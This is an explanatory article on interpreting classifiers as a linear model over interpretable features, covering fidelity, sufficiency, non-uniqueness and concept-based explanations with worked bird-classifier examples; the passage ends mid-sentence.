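# Explaining a classifier as a linear model over interpretable features

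## What it means to split a classifier into features and a linear model

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. The classes may be bird species for a photograph, or "spam" and "not spam" for an e-mail. Most classifiers for images and text are now neural networks, which compute their output through many layers of arithmetic, using millions or billions of numbers learned in training. Anyone with access to the network can inspect this arithmetic, but doing so rarely helps explain why the network classified one photograph as a finch and another as a duck.

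One common way to explain a classifier is to describe it in two steps. The first step turns the input into quantities that a person understands, such as how red a bird's crown is. The second step is a linear model, which multiplies each quantity by a weight and adds up the products. If the two steps together give the same or nearly the same outputs as the classifier, they can serve as an explanation of it.

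In symbols, the first step is a feature map φ (many papers say "embedding"), a function that takes an input x and returns φ(x), a list of numbers with one entry per feature. The second step is the linear head. It consists of a table of weights W, with a row for each class and a column for each feature, and a constant b for each class. The whole classifier is then

f(x) = Wφ(x) + b

The result f(x) holds one score per class, called a logit, and the classifier converts these logits into probabilities. A yes-or-no question needs only one logit z. The probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a logit of 0 means an even chance. With many classes, the classifier raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities sum to one.

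A feature's contribution to a logit is its weight times its value. The logit is the sum of these contributions plus the constant.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a classifier predicts whether a photograph shows a common redpoll, a small finch with a red patch on its head. It uses three features, each ranging from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and a constant of −0.5.

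| Feature | Value in this photo | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crown | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Long beak | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Webbed feet | 0 | −3 | 0 |

The logit is 2 − 0.2 + 0 − 0.5 = 1.3, which gives a probability of about 0.79. Only the red crown raises the logit, and the slightly long beak lowers it a little.

Suppose we remove the crown by setting its value to 0 and leave the other two features alone. The logit falls by 2, to −0.7, and the probability drops to about 0.33. This flips the classifier's answer, and we can calculate the change without running the classifier again. Setting a feature to a chosen value and observing the new prediction is called an intervention.

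Webbed feet have the largest weight in the table but contribute nothing to this bird's score. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of case to separate attribution from importance. A feature's contribution is what it added to the score on this input, while its weight gives the effect of changing it. A photograph of the same bird with webbed feet would score −1.7, a probability of about 0.15. The book also warns that ranking features by weight is only meaningful if the features are on the same scale and uncorrelated. Measuring beak length in millimetres instead of on a scale from 0 to 1 would shrink its weight without changing the classifier's output.

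The features' contributions add up in logits but not in probabilities. Removing the crown always lowers the logit by 2. This lowers the probability by 0.45 in the original photo, but by only 0.13 for the web-footed bird, because its probability was already low.

### Why the second step is usually linear

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, give three reasons for regarding a linear model as interpretable. Its inputs correspond to things that somebody has observed or measured. The sign and size of each weight show which way a feature pushes the prediction and how strongly. And because the model only adds, the effect of one feature does not depend on the others. This last property made the crown calculation easy. In a formula that multiplied crown by feet, the effect of removing the crown would depend on the feet.

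Addition also suits the way people ask for explanations. Mucsányi and colleagues draw on research about human explanation to argue that a question like "why a redpoll?" usually implies a comparison, such as "rather than a sparrow?". With a linear head, we can answer the full question, because the difference between two logits is also a sum of contributions, weighted by the difference between the two rows of W. Suppose the sparrow row has a weight of −1 for a red crown and the same weight as the redpoll row for a long beak. Then in this photo the crown puts redpoll 3 points ahead of sparrow, while the beak doesn't affect the choice between them because it lowers both scores equally.

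Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, list linear models, decision trees and if-then rules as the kinds of model that the field recognises as interpretable. But linear models dominate in explanations of neural networks. Mucsányi and colleagues say that all the attribution methods they review rely on a linear model somewhere to be intelligible. They suggest trying to prove that any reasonable method must do so, which is so far only an intuition.

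Linearity alone also doesn't make a model interpretable. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, users can't be expected to understand why the model made that prediction, even if they can see every weight.

### Deep networks already have a linear head

Nearly everything above applies to most ordinary deep classifiers, because they end in a linear layer. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) treats a deep network as a feature extractor followed by a linear "decision layer". In ResNet-50, a standard image network, that layer computes each class's score from 2,048 features. The usual version of ImageNet, the photograph collection on which researchers often train it, has 1,000 classes, so W has about two million entries.

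A language model is also a classifier that ends in a linear model. Its classes are tokens, the words and word fragments of its vocabulary. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the network as condensing the text into a list of numbers h, the hidden state, and computing the logit of each token y as the dot product of h and y's row of the output matrix. This is the same linear formula, with h in place of φ(x) and no constant.

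The split is exact for these networks, but it explains almost nothing. When φ is everything before the last layer, its entries are unnamed numbers, and there is no reason to expect each one to track something people have a word for. Wong and colleagues studied a network that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. They took the features with the largest weights for *positive* sentiment and looked for the words that activated each one. The second feature on the list responded to words with a negative meaning, so a person who guessed its meaning from its weight would have got the explanation backwards.

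Deep networks lack a readable φ. In *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, Barbiero (2026) describes interpretable networks as three parts in sequence: a backbone that produces a hidden representation, a map from that representation to concepts with human meaning, and a map from those concepts to the prediction. He notes that the last map is a simple linear model in most work on interpretability, including the original concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers trained to predict named features and then predict the label from them.

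Here φ includes both the backbone and the map to concepts, and the backbone is still opaque. The table for the redpoll shows that a red-crown value of 1 added 2 points, but not how the network computed that 1. A detector that responded to any red blob in the upper half of the picture would produce the same table.

Another way to get a readable φ is to ignore the network's own features and choose different ones for the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish the features a model uses from an "interpretable representation" of the same input. A text classifier may use word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, while the explanation uses a list of which words are present. For an image, the explanation can use patches of similar pixels, each either present or greyed out. However, some behaviour can't be described using the chosen features. Their example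 is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which can't be explained by which patches are present because the sepia covers the whole image.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Once the explanation is a separate object from the classifier, somebody has to check that the two agree. Fidelity is how closely the explanation reproduces the classifier's outputs. Accuracy is how often a classifier's outputs match the true labels. Guidotti and colleagues define the two side by side and note that researchers measure them with the same formulas. The only change is the answer key, which for fidelity is the output of the classifier and not the truth. Take a photograph of a duck that the classifier labels "redpoll":

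- If the explanation also yields "redpoll", it is faithful and wrong.
- If the explanation yields "duck", it is right and unfaithful.

An explanation is supposed to do the first. A person who wants to find the classifier's mistakes needs an explanation that reproduces them.

The gap between the two measures can be large. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network's outputs. (This is regression, which predicts a quantity instead of a class, but the same logic applies.) The surrogate's R², the share of the variation in the target that a model reproduces, where 1 is perfect, was 0.92 against the network's outputs but only 0.67 against the true costs. On the true costs, the network itself scored 0.87 and an ordinary linear model fitted directly to the data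 scored 0.78, so the surrogate predicted costs less accurately than the ordinary linear model despite imitating the network closely.

Eshbaugh also trained a network on Californian house prices, using only the middle 80 per cent of the income range, and tested it separately on the richest tenth. The surrogate predicted prices much worse than the network in the middle group and better than the network in the richest group, although its fidelity was about 0.65 in both. The networks and datasets are small, so the exact figures should not be generalised, but a single case is enough to show that fidelity cannot substitute for a measure of predictive accuracy.

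High accuracy doesn't prove that a classifier relies on relevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it classified 94 per cent of unseen posts correctly. Their explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The explanation was valuable because it reflected what the classifier used to make its prediction, rather than what a person would consider relevant.

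Some definitions of fidelity require more than matching outputs. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) defines it as agreement with the mechanisms the model used to reach its prediction. Mucsányi and colleagues call the property soundness and require an explanation to identify the true cause. The difference matters when features occur together. If every bird with a red crown in the test photographs also has a pink breast, a surrogate that puts its weight on the breast can match the classifier on every photograph, even though the classifier uses only the crown. An intervention that changes only the breast color would reveal this, because it would change the surrogate's output but not the classifier's. Below, fidelity means agreement of outputs unless stated otherwise.

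### Three places to linearise

A deep network as a whole is not linear in its input, so any linear description of it must be partial or approximate. Mucsányi and colleagues sort linear explanation methods by what they make linear and where. The network can be written as f(x) = h(g(x)), where g turns the input into intermediate features and h turns those features into a score.

A linear model can approximate the whole network near one input, just as a smooth curve looks straight when you zoom in far enough. The gradient of the network at one photograph gives a linear formula that holds for very small changes to that photograph. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, instead fits a small linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of one input.

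If h, the second part of the classifier, is already linear, nothing needs approximating, and the explanation applies to all photographs. Class activation maps, which trace a class score back to regions of the image, work this way. However, the explanation is in terms of g(x), so a reader has to be able to make sense of g(x).

If h, the second part of the classifier, is not linear, its gradient at g(x) gives a linear approximation of h near that point. TCAV uses this gradient to test how sensitive a class score is to a concept such as "striped".

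A linear explanation that is correct near one input can be badly wrong near another. In a toy example, let the redpoll score be 2 × crown × (1 − feet), so that a red crown counts only when the bird has no webbed feet. The crown then has a weight of 2 near a photo of a red-crowned bird without webbed feet, but a weight of 0 near a photo of a red-crowned bird with them. A single linear formula for all birds would also be inaccurate. If the four combinations of crown and feet are equally common, the best such formula is 0.5 + crown − feet, which is off by 0.5 on every combination and has a fidelity, measured by R², of about 0.67.

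Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that an explanation cannot be both fully sound and fully explainable. The network is a perfect description of itself that no person can follow, whereas a linear approximation of the whole network is easy to follow but is no longer the same model. They say every method lies somewhere on the frontier between these two extremes.

This claim is unproven as stated, and it needs at least one restriction. The same textbook counts a linear model with a few understandable features as sound by definition, so the claim can only concern classifiers that do not already have that form. Whether a classifier has that form also depends on which features we allow. If we add a fourth feature to the toy case, "red crown without webbed feet", which any birdwatcher would understand, the score is exactly 2 times that feature for every bird.

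## When such a split exists and when it is unique

Whether a split exists depends on the choice of features. In the toy redpoll example, adding one feature made the score exactly linear. For a given feature map, a split requires that the features determine the classifier's output and that the output depend on them linearly.

### Sufficiency

Suppose two photographs have the same feature values, with a crown of 1, a beak of 0.2 and no webbed feet. The second step receives only these three numbers, so it gives both photographs the same score, whatever formula it uses. If the classifier scores them differently, perhaps because one of the birds is sitting on snow, no second step can reproduce it. An exact split therefore requires that

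if φ(x) = φ(x′), then f(x) = f(x′)

If we put no restriction on the second step, an exact split exists exactly when the classifier gives the same score to all inputs with the same feature values. The second step can then be a table that lists the score for each combination of feature values that occurs. Statisticians call features that determine the score in this way sufficient.

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, describe sufficiency as a symmetry, meaning that any change to the input that leaves all the concepts unchanged must also leave the output unchanged. Turning a photograph of an apple upside down doesn't make the apple less round, so a classifier that relies only on roundness must give the same score either way up. One way to test sufficiency is to change the background while holding the features fixed and see whether the score changes.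 A change in a single pair of photographs is enough to refute sufficiency, but unchanged scores can't prove it, however many pairs are tested.

Sufficiency is easy to get if the features don't have to be readable. The raw pixels are sufficient for any image classifier.

### Linearity and exclusive-or

For the second step to be linear, each logit must also equal a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. We can test this without knowing the weights. As Barbiero and colleagues point out, the value of a linear function at c is the average of its values at c + δ and c − δ. The function c² fails this test because the average is c² + δ². So if the second step is linear, two pairs of inputs with the same total for each feature must also have the same total for each logit.

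Exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two features is present, is the standard example of a function that fails this test.

| x1 | x2 | Exclusive-or | Product x1x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The top and bottom rows together contain one x1 and one x2, as do the two middle rows, so a linear model must give both pairs the same total output. The actual totals are 0 for one pair and 2 for the other, so no choice of weights fits exactly. If the four rows are equally common, the best linear fit is the constant 0.5, with a weight of 0 on both features, because neither feature alone is correlated with the output. This constant is off by 0.5 on every row, so its mean squared error is 0.25, the output's full variance, and its R² is 0.

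A linear head can't reproduce even the labels of a classifier that is positive when exactly one of two features is present. It would need b and w1 + w2 + b to be negative, and w1 + b and w2 + b to be positive. Both pairs add up to w1 + w2 + 2b, which can't be negative and positive at once. For some other nonlinear functions, a linear head can reproduce the labels but not the scores. For example, "both features present" is not linear, but x1 + x2 − 1.5 is positive exactly when both are present.

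Adding the product x1x2 as a third feature makes exclusive-or exactly linear:

x1 + x2 − 2x1x2

This repairs the fit but makes the explanation harder to use. When both features are present, the contributions are 1, 1 and −2. A reader who wants to know what would happen without x1 can't just subtract its contribution, because removing x1 also sets the product to 0. Subtracting 1 from the score of 0 gives −1, which no input has, while the correct answer is 1. The crown calculation in the redpoll example was easy because we could change one feature without changing the others, which we can't do here. The product also needs its own explanation, because the interaction between the two features has moved from the linear head into the feature map.

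The number of terms can grow quickly as features are added. Written with products, the version of exclusive-or that is 1 when an odd number of ten features is present has 1,023 terms, one for every non-empty combination of the ten. A single feature, "an odd number of the ten is present", with a weight of 1 would also work, but it only restates the classifier's answer.

### The smallest possible error

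Most real classifiers will fail at least one of the two conditions for any readable set of features, so the practical question is how badly. Think of a logit as a long list of values, one per input, and of each feature as another such list. All the weighted sums of the features and a constant form a flat space, the span of the features. The best linear fit is the point in that space closest to f, which mathematicians call the projection of f and write Pf. The smallest squared error that any linear head can reach is what remains:

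min over w and b of E[(f(x) − w·φ(x) − b)²] = E[(f(x) − Pf(x))²]

Here E is the average over inputs. The leftover f − Pf is uncorrelated with every feature, so changing the weights can't reduce it further.

It is useful to divide this error by cause. Let m(x) be the average logit over all inputs that have the same features as x. Then the error is

E[(f − m)²] + E[(m − Pf)²]

The part of the error with f − m comes from insufficient features, and the part with m − Pf comes from non-linearity. In the toy redpoll case, with the four combinations of crown and feet equally common, the score is 2 for red-crowned birds without webbed feet and 0 for all others. If crown is the only feature, the best prediction is 1 for red-crowned birds and 0 for the rest. The squared error is 0.5, and all of it comes from insufficiency because the feature map doesn't include the feet. If we use both features, the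 squared error is 0.25, and all of it comes from non-linearity. The R² values, 0.33 and 0.67, don't show that the first model needs another feature while the second needs the product of its two features.

Barbiero and colleagues describe the same two losses in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The input holds at least as much information about the answer as the concepts do, and the concepts hold at least as much as the prediction a restricted second step makes from them. Barbiero and colleagues also trained a small language model to predict each token from 623 concepts through a linear head. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was more than ten times that of an ordinary model of similar size. They conclude that the concepts are insufficient for predicting the next token. That is probably right,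 but part of the gap could come from limiting the head to linear combinations.

The projection also depends on which inputs go into the average. If no bird in the data has both a red crown and webbed feet, then 2 × crown reproduces the toy score exactly on that data but gives the wrong score for any bird that has both.

### Completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turn sufficiency into a score. They cut a trained network f at a hidden layer and write h for everything after the cut. Each concept is a direction in the hidden layer, and v(x) records how strongly the input x points along each direction. They then look for the function g that best rebuilds the hidden layer from v(x) alone, and run h on the result. The completeness score is

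η = (sup over g of P[y = argmax h(g(v(x)))] − a) / (P[y = argmax f(x)] − a)

In this formula, y is the true label, argmax picks the class with the highest probability, "sup over g" means the best that any g can achieve, and a is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 0 means the concepts are no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means they allow the same accuracy as the full network.

In one experiment, researchers found four concepts in a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with an accuracy of 0.9. The concepts had a completeness of 0.97, which means that they alone gave an accuracy of about 0.89 if random guessing is right half the time. Each concept corresponds to a group of similar ten-word passages, and one group consists mostly of direct criticism, such as "wasting my time with a comment but this movie". The network does respond to this concept, since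 its average score fell from 0.516 to 0.103 when the researchers appended five passages from the group to every test review.

A completeness of 0.97 doesn't mean that a linear head over the four concepts would work. Completeness measures how sufficient the concepts are when g can be any function, and in the experiments g was a small neural network with 500 hidden units. In one of the paper's examples, the output is the exclusive-or of m independent features. Any m − 1 of them have a completeness of 0, and all m together have a completeness of 1. A linear head over all m would still do no better than a constant. Yeh and colleagues add that TCAV, which tests concepts by their gradients, might miss these features because it assumes a first-order relationship.

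Because the formula uses true labels, the score also mixes fidelity with accuracy. A set of concepts can have a high score without reproducing the network's mistakes, and if g happened to correct some of them, the score would exceed 1. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) instead treats the score as a measure of how well the concepts predict the classifier's own answer h(x). For a yes-or-no classifier and one yes-or-no concept, both coded as +1 and −1, it derives a closed form:

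S = 1/2 + 1/2 × (|E[h(x) | c = 1]| × P(c = 1) + |E[h(x) | c = −1]| × P(c = −1))

This amounts to guessing the classifier's more common answer in each group. Suppose half of all photographs show a red crown, and the classifier answers "redpoll" for 90 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest. The averages are 0.8 and −0.6, so S is 0.85. For exclusive-or with only x1 known, both averages are 0 and S is 0.5, the same as guessing at random.

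High completeness also doesn't make concepts readable. Yeh and colleagues prove, under assumptions they call extremely stringent, that the principal components of the hidden layer maximise a score closely related to completeness. These are the directions along which the layer's values vary most, and people usually can't interpret them.

Completeness also has a version in terms of information. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes it as

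I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

The left side is the information that the input X still provides about the label Y once the concepts C are known. For exclusive-or, it is one bit if C contains only x1 and zero if C contains both features. *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* (2026) states that this information is zero if and only if C is sufficient, meaning that the probabilities of Y given X are a function of C alone.

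The condition concerns the explanation if Y is the classifier's output, and the task if Y is the true label, as in Espinosa Zarlenga's paper. A bird's anatomy may determine its species without determining the output of a classifier that uses the snow.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept sets are typically incomplete even for the task, because labelling many concepts is expensive and it is hard to know in advance which ones will matter. For example, a set of animal concepts that lacks "scales" is no good for recognising reptiles. He also notes that models with automatically generated concepts still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. This is weaker evidence of incompleteness, since a second step that is too simple would produce the same shortfall.

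### Why the split is never unique

If one exact split exists, there are infinitely many. The least useful is the trivial split, which uses the classifier's own logits as its features (φ = f) with a weight of 1, so it is exact but explains nothing. Requiring the features to be a sufficient summary of the input doesn't rule it out. *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* notes that the output probabilities are a sufficient summary, and that every other sufficient summary determines them. In that sense the trivial split is the most compressed one possible. At the other extreme, a large enough collection of random features can often fit a classifier closely if nearly all of them have non-zero weights.

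Even if we keep the number of features fixed, we can mix them. For any invertible matrix A,

Wφ(x) = (WA⁻¹)(Aφ(x))

The new features are Aφ, the new weights are WA⁻¹, and every output stays the same. In the redpoll example, crown and beak had weights of 2 and −1. Replace them with their sum and their difference, and the weights become 0.5 and 1.5:

2 × crown − beak = 0.5 × (crown + beak) + 1.5 × (crown − beak)

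For the photo with a crown of 1 and a beak of 0.2, the original contributions are 2 and −0.2, and the new ones are 0.6 and 1.2. Both pairs add up to 1.8. The beak counts slightly against a redpoll in the original version, but nothing does in the new one.

More data doesn't settle which version is right. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) proves that fitting a linear head by maximum likelihood, the usual method, produces the same classifier from the mixed features as from the original ones. The two versions therefore have the same accuracy and fidelity on any test.

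*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves that if two networks of the same form have the same output probabilities and meet a diversity condition, their features can differ only by mixing, that is, by an invertible linear map. The diversity condition is roughly that the differences between the rows of W point in as many independent directions as there are features. ResNet-50 doesn't meet it on ImageNet, because it has 2,048 features and the thousand classes give at most 999 independent differences. Language models can meet it, since they usually have far more tokens in their vocabulary than numbers in the hidden state. The version of the proof in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) assumes exactly equal probabilities for every input and every label, which two separately trained networks will hardly ever have.

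Two networks may learn matching features that differ from the factors that produced the data. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) therefore distinguishes between showing that learned features agree with each other and showing that they agree with those factors.

Unambiguous features can still have ambiguous weights. If the red-crown and pink-breast features have the same value for every bird in the data, a weight of 2 on either one alone gives the same scores as a weight of 1 on each. The projection is still unique, but it can be written in terms of the features in more than one way.

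### Demands that narrow the choice

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes misspecification, where even the best explanation of the allowed kind fits poorly, from non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. When explanations are derived from a classifier's inputs and outputs, it recommends restricting which ones are allowed. Sparsity, non-negativity and human labels are common restrictions.

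Requiring sparsity, meaning few non-zero weights, helps less than one might expect for a single classifier. The redpoll weights (2, −1) and (0.5, 1.5) are equally sparse, and the trivial split is sparser than either. If there are no more classes than features, and no class's weights are a combination of the others', we can always mix the features until each class depends on exactly one feature, its own logit. Sparsity begins to exclude mixtures only when many classes share a smaller number of features.

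Lachapelle and colleagues prove a result for that situation, assuming infinitely many tasks that share one set of true features, with each task using only some of them. If the learned features allow every task's head to be as sparse as the true one, they are the true features, up to order and scale. But the weights have to vary richly from task to task, and a finite list of weight vectors doesn't satisfy the assumptions, so the theorem doesn't directly cover a single trained classifier. *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (2023) also identifies the features up to order and scale, by assuming that each task's features divide into causal and spurious ones. Neither result provides names for the features.

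Non-negativity forbids negative feature values and negative weights, so that contributions can't cancel. This excludes crown − beak, which is negative for a long-beaked bird with a plain head. It doesn't exclude every mixture. If the weights on crown and beak were 3 and 1, we could write

3 × crown + beak = 2 × crown + 1 × (crown + beak)

and nothing on either side is negative. The ambiguity does disappear, apart from order and scale, if each feature occurs alone in some input and some class uses that feature alone. A matrix with no negative entries whose inverse also has none can only reorder and rescale. Whether bird photographs come close to this is an empirical matter, since a crown rarely appears without a beak.

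Labels tie features to named concepts. If people mark which photographs show a red crown and training forces one feature to match the marks, that feature can no longer be the sum of crown and beak. But this doesn't fix the feature's scale. Barbiero and colleagues require only that the model's value for a concept goes up whenever the person's does. On a scale from 0 to 1, a redness score and its square both meet this requirement, but a logit that is linear in one is not linear in the other. A feature that matches its labels can also carry other information, a problem called leakage that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tries to fix. Even a perfectly labelled set of features can be insufficient.

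### Whether similar models get similar explanations

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) studied this ambiguity in practice in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*. They used 1,367 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for how authentic they looked. They froze six pretrained image networks and trained a small predictor on top of each one to estimate the average rating. They repeated the training ten times per network with different random starts and different divisions of the data. The best networks reached a correlation of about 0.63 with the human ratings, compared with a maximum of about 0.82 given the noise in the ratings.

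They then made heatmaps of the image regions that mattered to each prediction, using LIME and two other methods: Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer, and pixel masking, which covers small squares one at a time. Heatmaps for the same network hardly changed between training runs, with average correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 for Grad-CAM and 0.76 to 0.88 for LIME. Between different networks, agreement was moderate at best for Grad-CAM, low for LIME and close to zero for pixel masking. The main exception was VGG16 and VGG19, which are two versions of the same design.

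VGG16 and EfficientNetB3 turned out to be predicting authenticity largely by tracking image quality. Their predictions had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with people's ratings of authenticity. But those ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with ratings of image quality, so a network can do well on authenticity by tracking quality. After Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the part that quality could explain, the correlations fell to 0.01 for VGG16 and 0.20 for EfficientNetB3.

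This is good evidence that models with similar accuracy can rely on different features. It is weaker evidence of non-uniqueness in the strict sense, where the outputs are identical. Two predictors that each have a correlation of 0.6 with the ratings can disagree about many images, and their explanations should then differ. Some of the difference between explanations may also come from poor fit, because the LIME surrogates had an average R² of only about 0.43 to 0.60 against the networks they approximated. The stability between runs is also less impressive than it looks, because every run used the same features from the frozen network and varied only the small predictor on top and its training images.

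## What makes the features interpretable

A linear head works equally well on a feature that means "red crown" and on one that nobody can describe, so splitting a classifier into φ and a linear head doesn't by itself make the features interpretable. An explanation requires a further condition on φ, and researchers disagree about what it should be.

### Linear models over engineered features

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) questions the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not, arguing that it depends on what "interpretable" means. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation from the input and weights in a reasonable time, which nobody can do for a linear model with thousands of features. A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation, so a linear model doesn't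 qualify if its features are heavily engineered from the raw data.

The redpoll classifier is both simulatable and decomposable, since it has only three features and a birdwatcher knows what each one means. Suppose we give it engineered features instead and keep its output on the photo the same, again with invented numbers:

| Feature | Value in this photo | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
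| Ratio of red to green in the top third, standardised | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.76 |
| Second principal component of edge lengths | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.04 |
| Texture strength at a scale of eight pixels | 0 | −2 | 0 |

With the constant of −0.5, the logit is 1.3, as before. The sum is just as easy, but a reader can't use it to work out what would happen without the red crown. Setting the first feature to 0 lowers the logit to −0.46, but because the feature is standardised, 0 means an average ratio of red to green near the top of the picture. A picture of a redpoll among green leaves could have that ratio, and so could one of a sparrow in front of a brick wall.

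Lipton adds that linear models often need such features to match the accuracy of deep networks, while networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed inputs, which are at least meaningful. This advantage is slight for photographs, because a pixel is easy to understand but nobody identifies a bird pixel by pixel. If we treat a network as a feature map with a linear head, its own layers compute the features through an elaborate series of steps, so Lipton's objection applies in full to the 2,048 features of ResNet-50.

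Papers that use Lipton's terms differ in whether they check the features. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) calls a model decomposable only if every input is readily interpretable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) counts the linear models in its benchmark as decomposable because they give each feature a single weight. By that reasoning alone, the engineered redpoll table would also count as decomposable.

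Readable features don't guarantee readable weights either. Lipton's example is a model of flu risk, where the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age. Suppose vaccination halves the risk, from 20 to 10 per cent for old people and from 4 to 2 per cent for young people, and that 80 per cent of the old but only 20 per cent of the young get vaccinated. If there are equally many of each, 8.4 per cent of vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 7.2 per cent of the unvaccinated. A model with only the vaccination feature will give it a positive weight, because vaccinated people are more likely to be old. A model that also has age will give vaccination a negative weight.

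### A user with a vocabulary and limited time

Lipton doesn't define what makes an input intuitive. The Standard Interpretable Model, the theory of Barbiero and colleagues, makes this depend on a particular user. The user has a fixed vocabulary, a way of scoring how well each word applies to an object, and limited capacity for computation. Such a user might score an object as 0.9 round and 0.3 small, and multiply the two to get 0.27 for "small and round". The theory then lays down three premises:

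- The model and the user agree on the meaning of each concept.
- Fixing the concepts fixes the model's output.
- The model combines concepts only in ways that the user can handle.

Barbiero and colleagues turn each premise into a symmetry, a rule about what must stay the same, or change together, when something else changes. From each symmetry they derive a constraint, an expression that is zero when the symmetry holds and can otherwise measure how badly a model breaks it.

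For the premise about meaning, let h(x) be the user's score for a word such as "red crown" and φ(x) the value of the model's feature with that name. Any change to the input that raises the user's score must also raise the model's:

if h(x′) > h(x), then φ(x′) > φ(x)

Here x′ is an altered version of x, or simply another photograph that the user scores higher. Writing Δh and Δφ for the two differences, the constraint is

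1[Δh > 0] × γ(Δφ) = 0

The first factor is 1 if the user sees an increase and 0 otherwise. The penalty function γ is zero if the feature increased and positive if it didn't.

Only the order of a feature's values matters, because the numbers on a scale are a convention, like inches and centimetres. Suppose a user rates the redness of three birds' crowns as 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. A feature with values of 0.45, 0.44 and 0.9 differs from these ratings by less than 0.04 on average, but it breaks the constraint because it puts the first two birds in the wrong order. A feature with values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 satisfies the constraint because it keeps the user's order. In a small simulation by Barbiero and colleagues, the network that came closest to the user's ratings also reversed the user's order most often.

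The premise about outputs is the sufficiency condition: f must not change if φ doesn't. To measure it, Barbiero and colleagues compare the gradients of the output and of the features. Every gradient of f has to be a weighted sum of the gradients of the features. The constraint is

1 − ‖QcᵀQf‖² / rank(∇f) = 0

The columns of Qf are perpendicular unit vectors that span the gradients of the model's outputs, and the columns of Qc do the same for the features. The double bars mean the sum of the squares of all entries, and the rank is the number of columns in Qf. The result is 0 if the features account for every direction in which the outputs change, and 1 if they account for none.

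For example, suppose a photograph is described by two numbers, the redness r of the crown and the amount of snow s, and r is the only feature. A logit of 2r + s has the gradient (2, 1). Its squared length is 5, of which 4 comes from the r direction, so the violation is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. For a logit of 2r, the violation is 0.

The premise about combinations depends on what the user can handle. For a user who can only follow linear formulas, Barbiero and colleagues use the averaging test described earlier. For infinitely small steps, it becomes the requirement that all second derivatives with respect to the features are zero:

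∂²f / ∂φᵢ∂φⱼ = 0 for every pair of features i and j

For a function to be linear in its features, all its second derivatives must be zero, including the mixed ones. The toy redpoll score, 2 × crown × (1 − feet), is linear in each feature when the other is fixed, but its mixed derivative is −2, so it fails. A test that varied one feature at a time would miss this. Other users need other equations. For example, someone who thinks in if-then rules needs a function that is constant within each region and jumps at the boundaries.

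The derivatives hold the rest of the input fixed, so this constraint alone would allow one set of weights for red apples and another for green ones, even if colour is not a feature. (Self-explaining neural networks also let the weights vary with the input.) This constraint forces the weights to be the same for every input only when combined with the premise about outputs.

### What a linear head contributes

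A linear head automatically satisfies the constraint on second derivatives. It doesn't fully satisfy the premise behind that constraint, because a sum of a thousand features also meets the constraint, and no user with limited time can follow a sum that long. Satisfying the premise also requires a limit on the number of features.

The head also satisfies the premise about outputs, because the gradient of Wφ(x) + b is a weighted sum of the feature gradients for any W. The premise doesn't require linearity, since a neural network that received only φ(x) would also satisfy it. It does rule out paths from the input to the score that bypass the features.

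A linear head does not help satisfy the premise about meaning. Barbiero and colleagues point out that linear models, decision trees and methods such as LIME assume that their inputs already match the user's concepts. The other two premises, that the score depends only on the features and that it does so linearly, refer to those concepts, so meeting them explains little if the assumption fails. In their comparison of methods, Barbiero and colleagues therefore count logistic regression (a linear model that predicts probabilities) as meeting none of the three premises. That seems right for pixels but harsh for some tabular data. For example, Lipton mentions credit scores that use logistic regression over features such as the number of late payments, which most borrowers will understand.

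Barbiero and colleagues also leave open whether their premises are complete. At least one gap appears when the user's concept is a plain yes or no. Take a red-crown feature that also responds slightly to snow:
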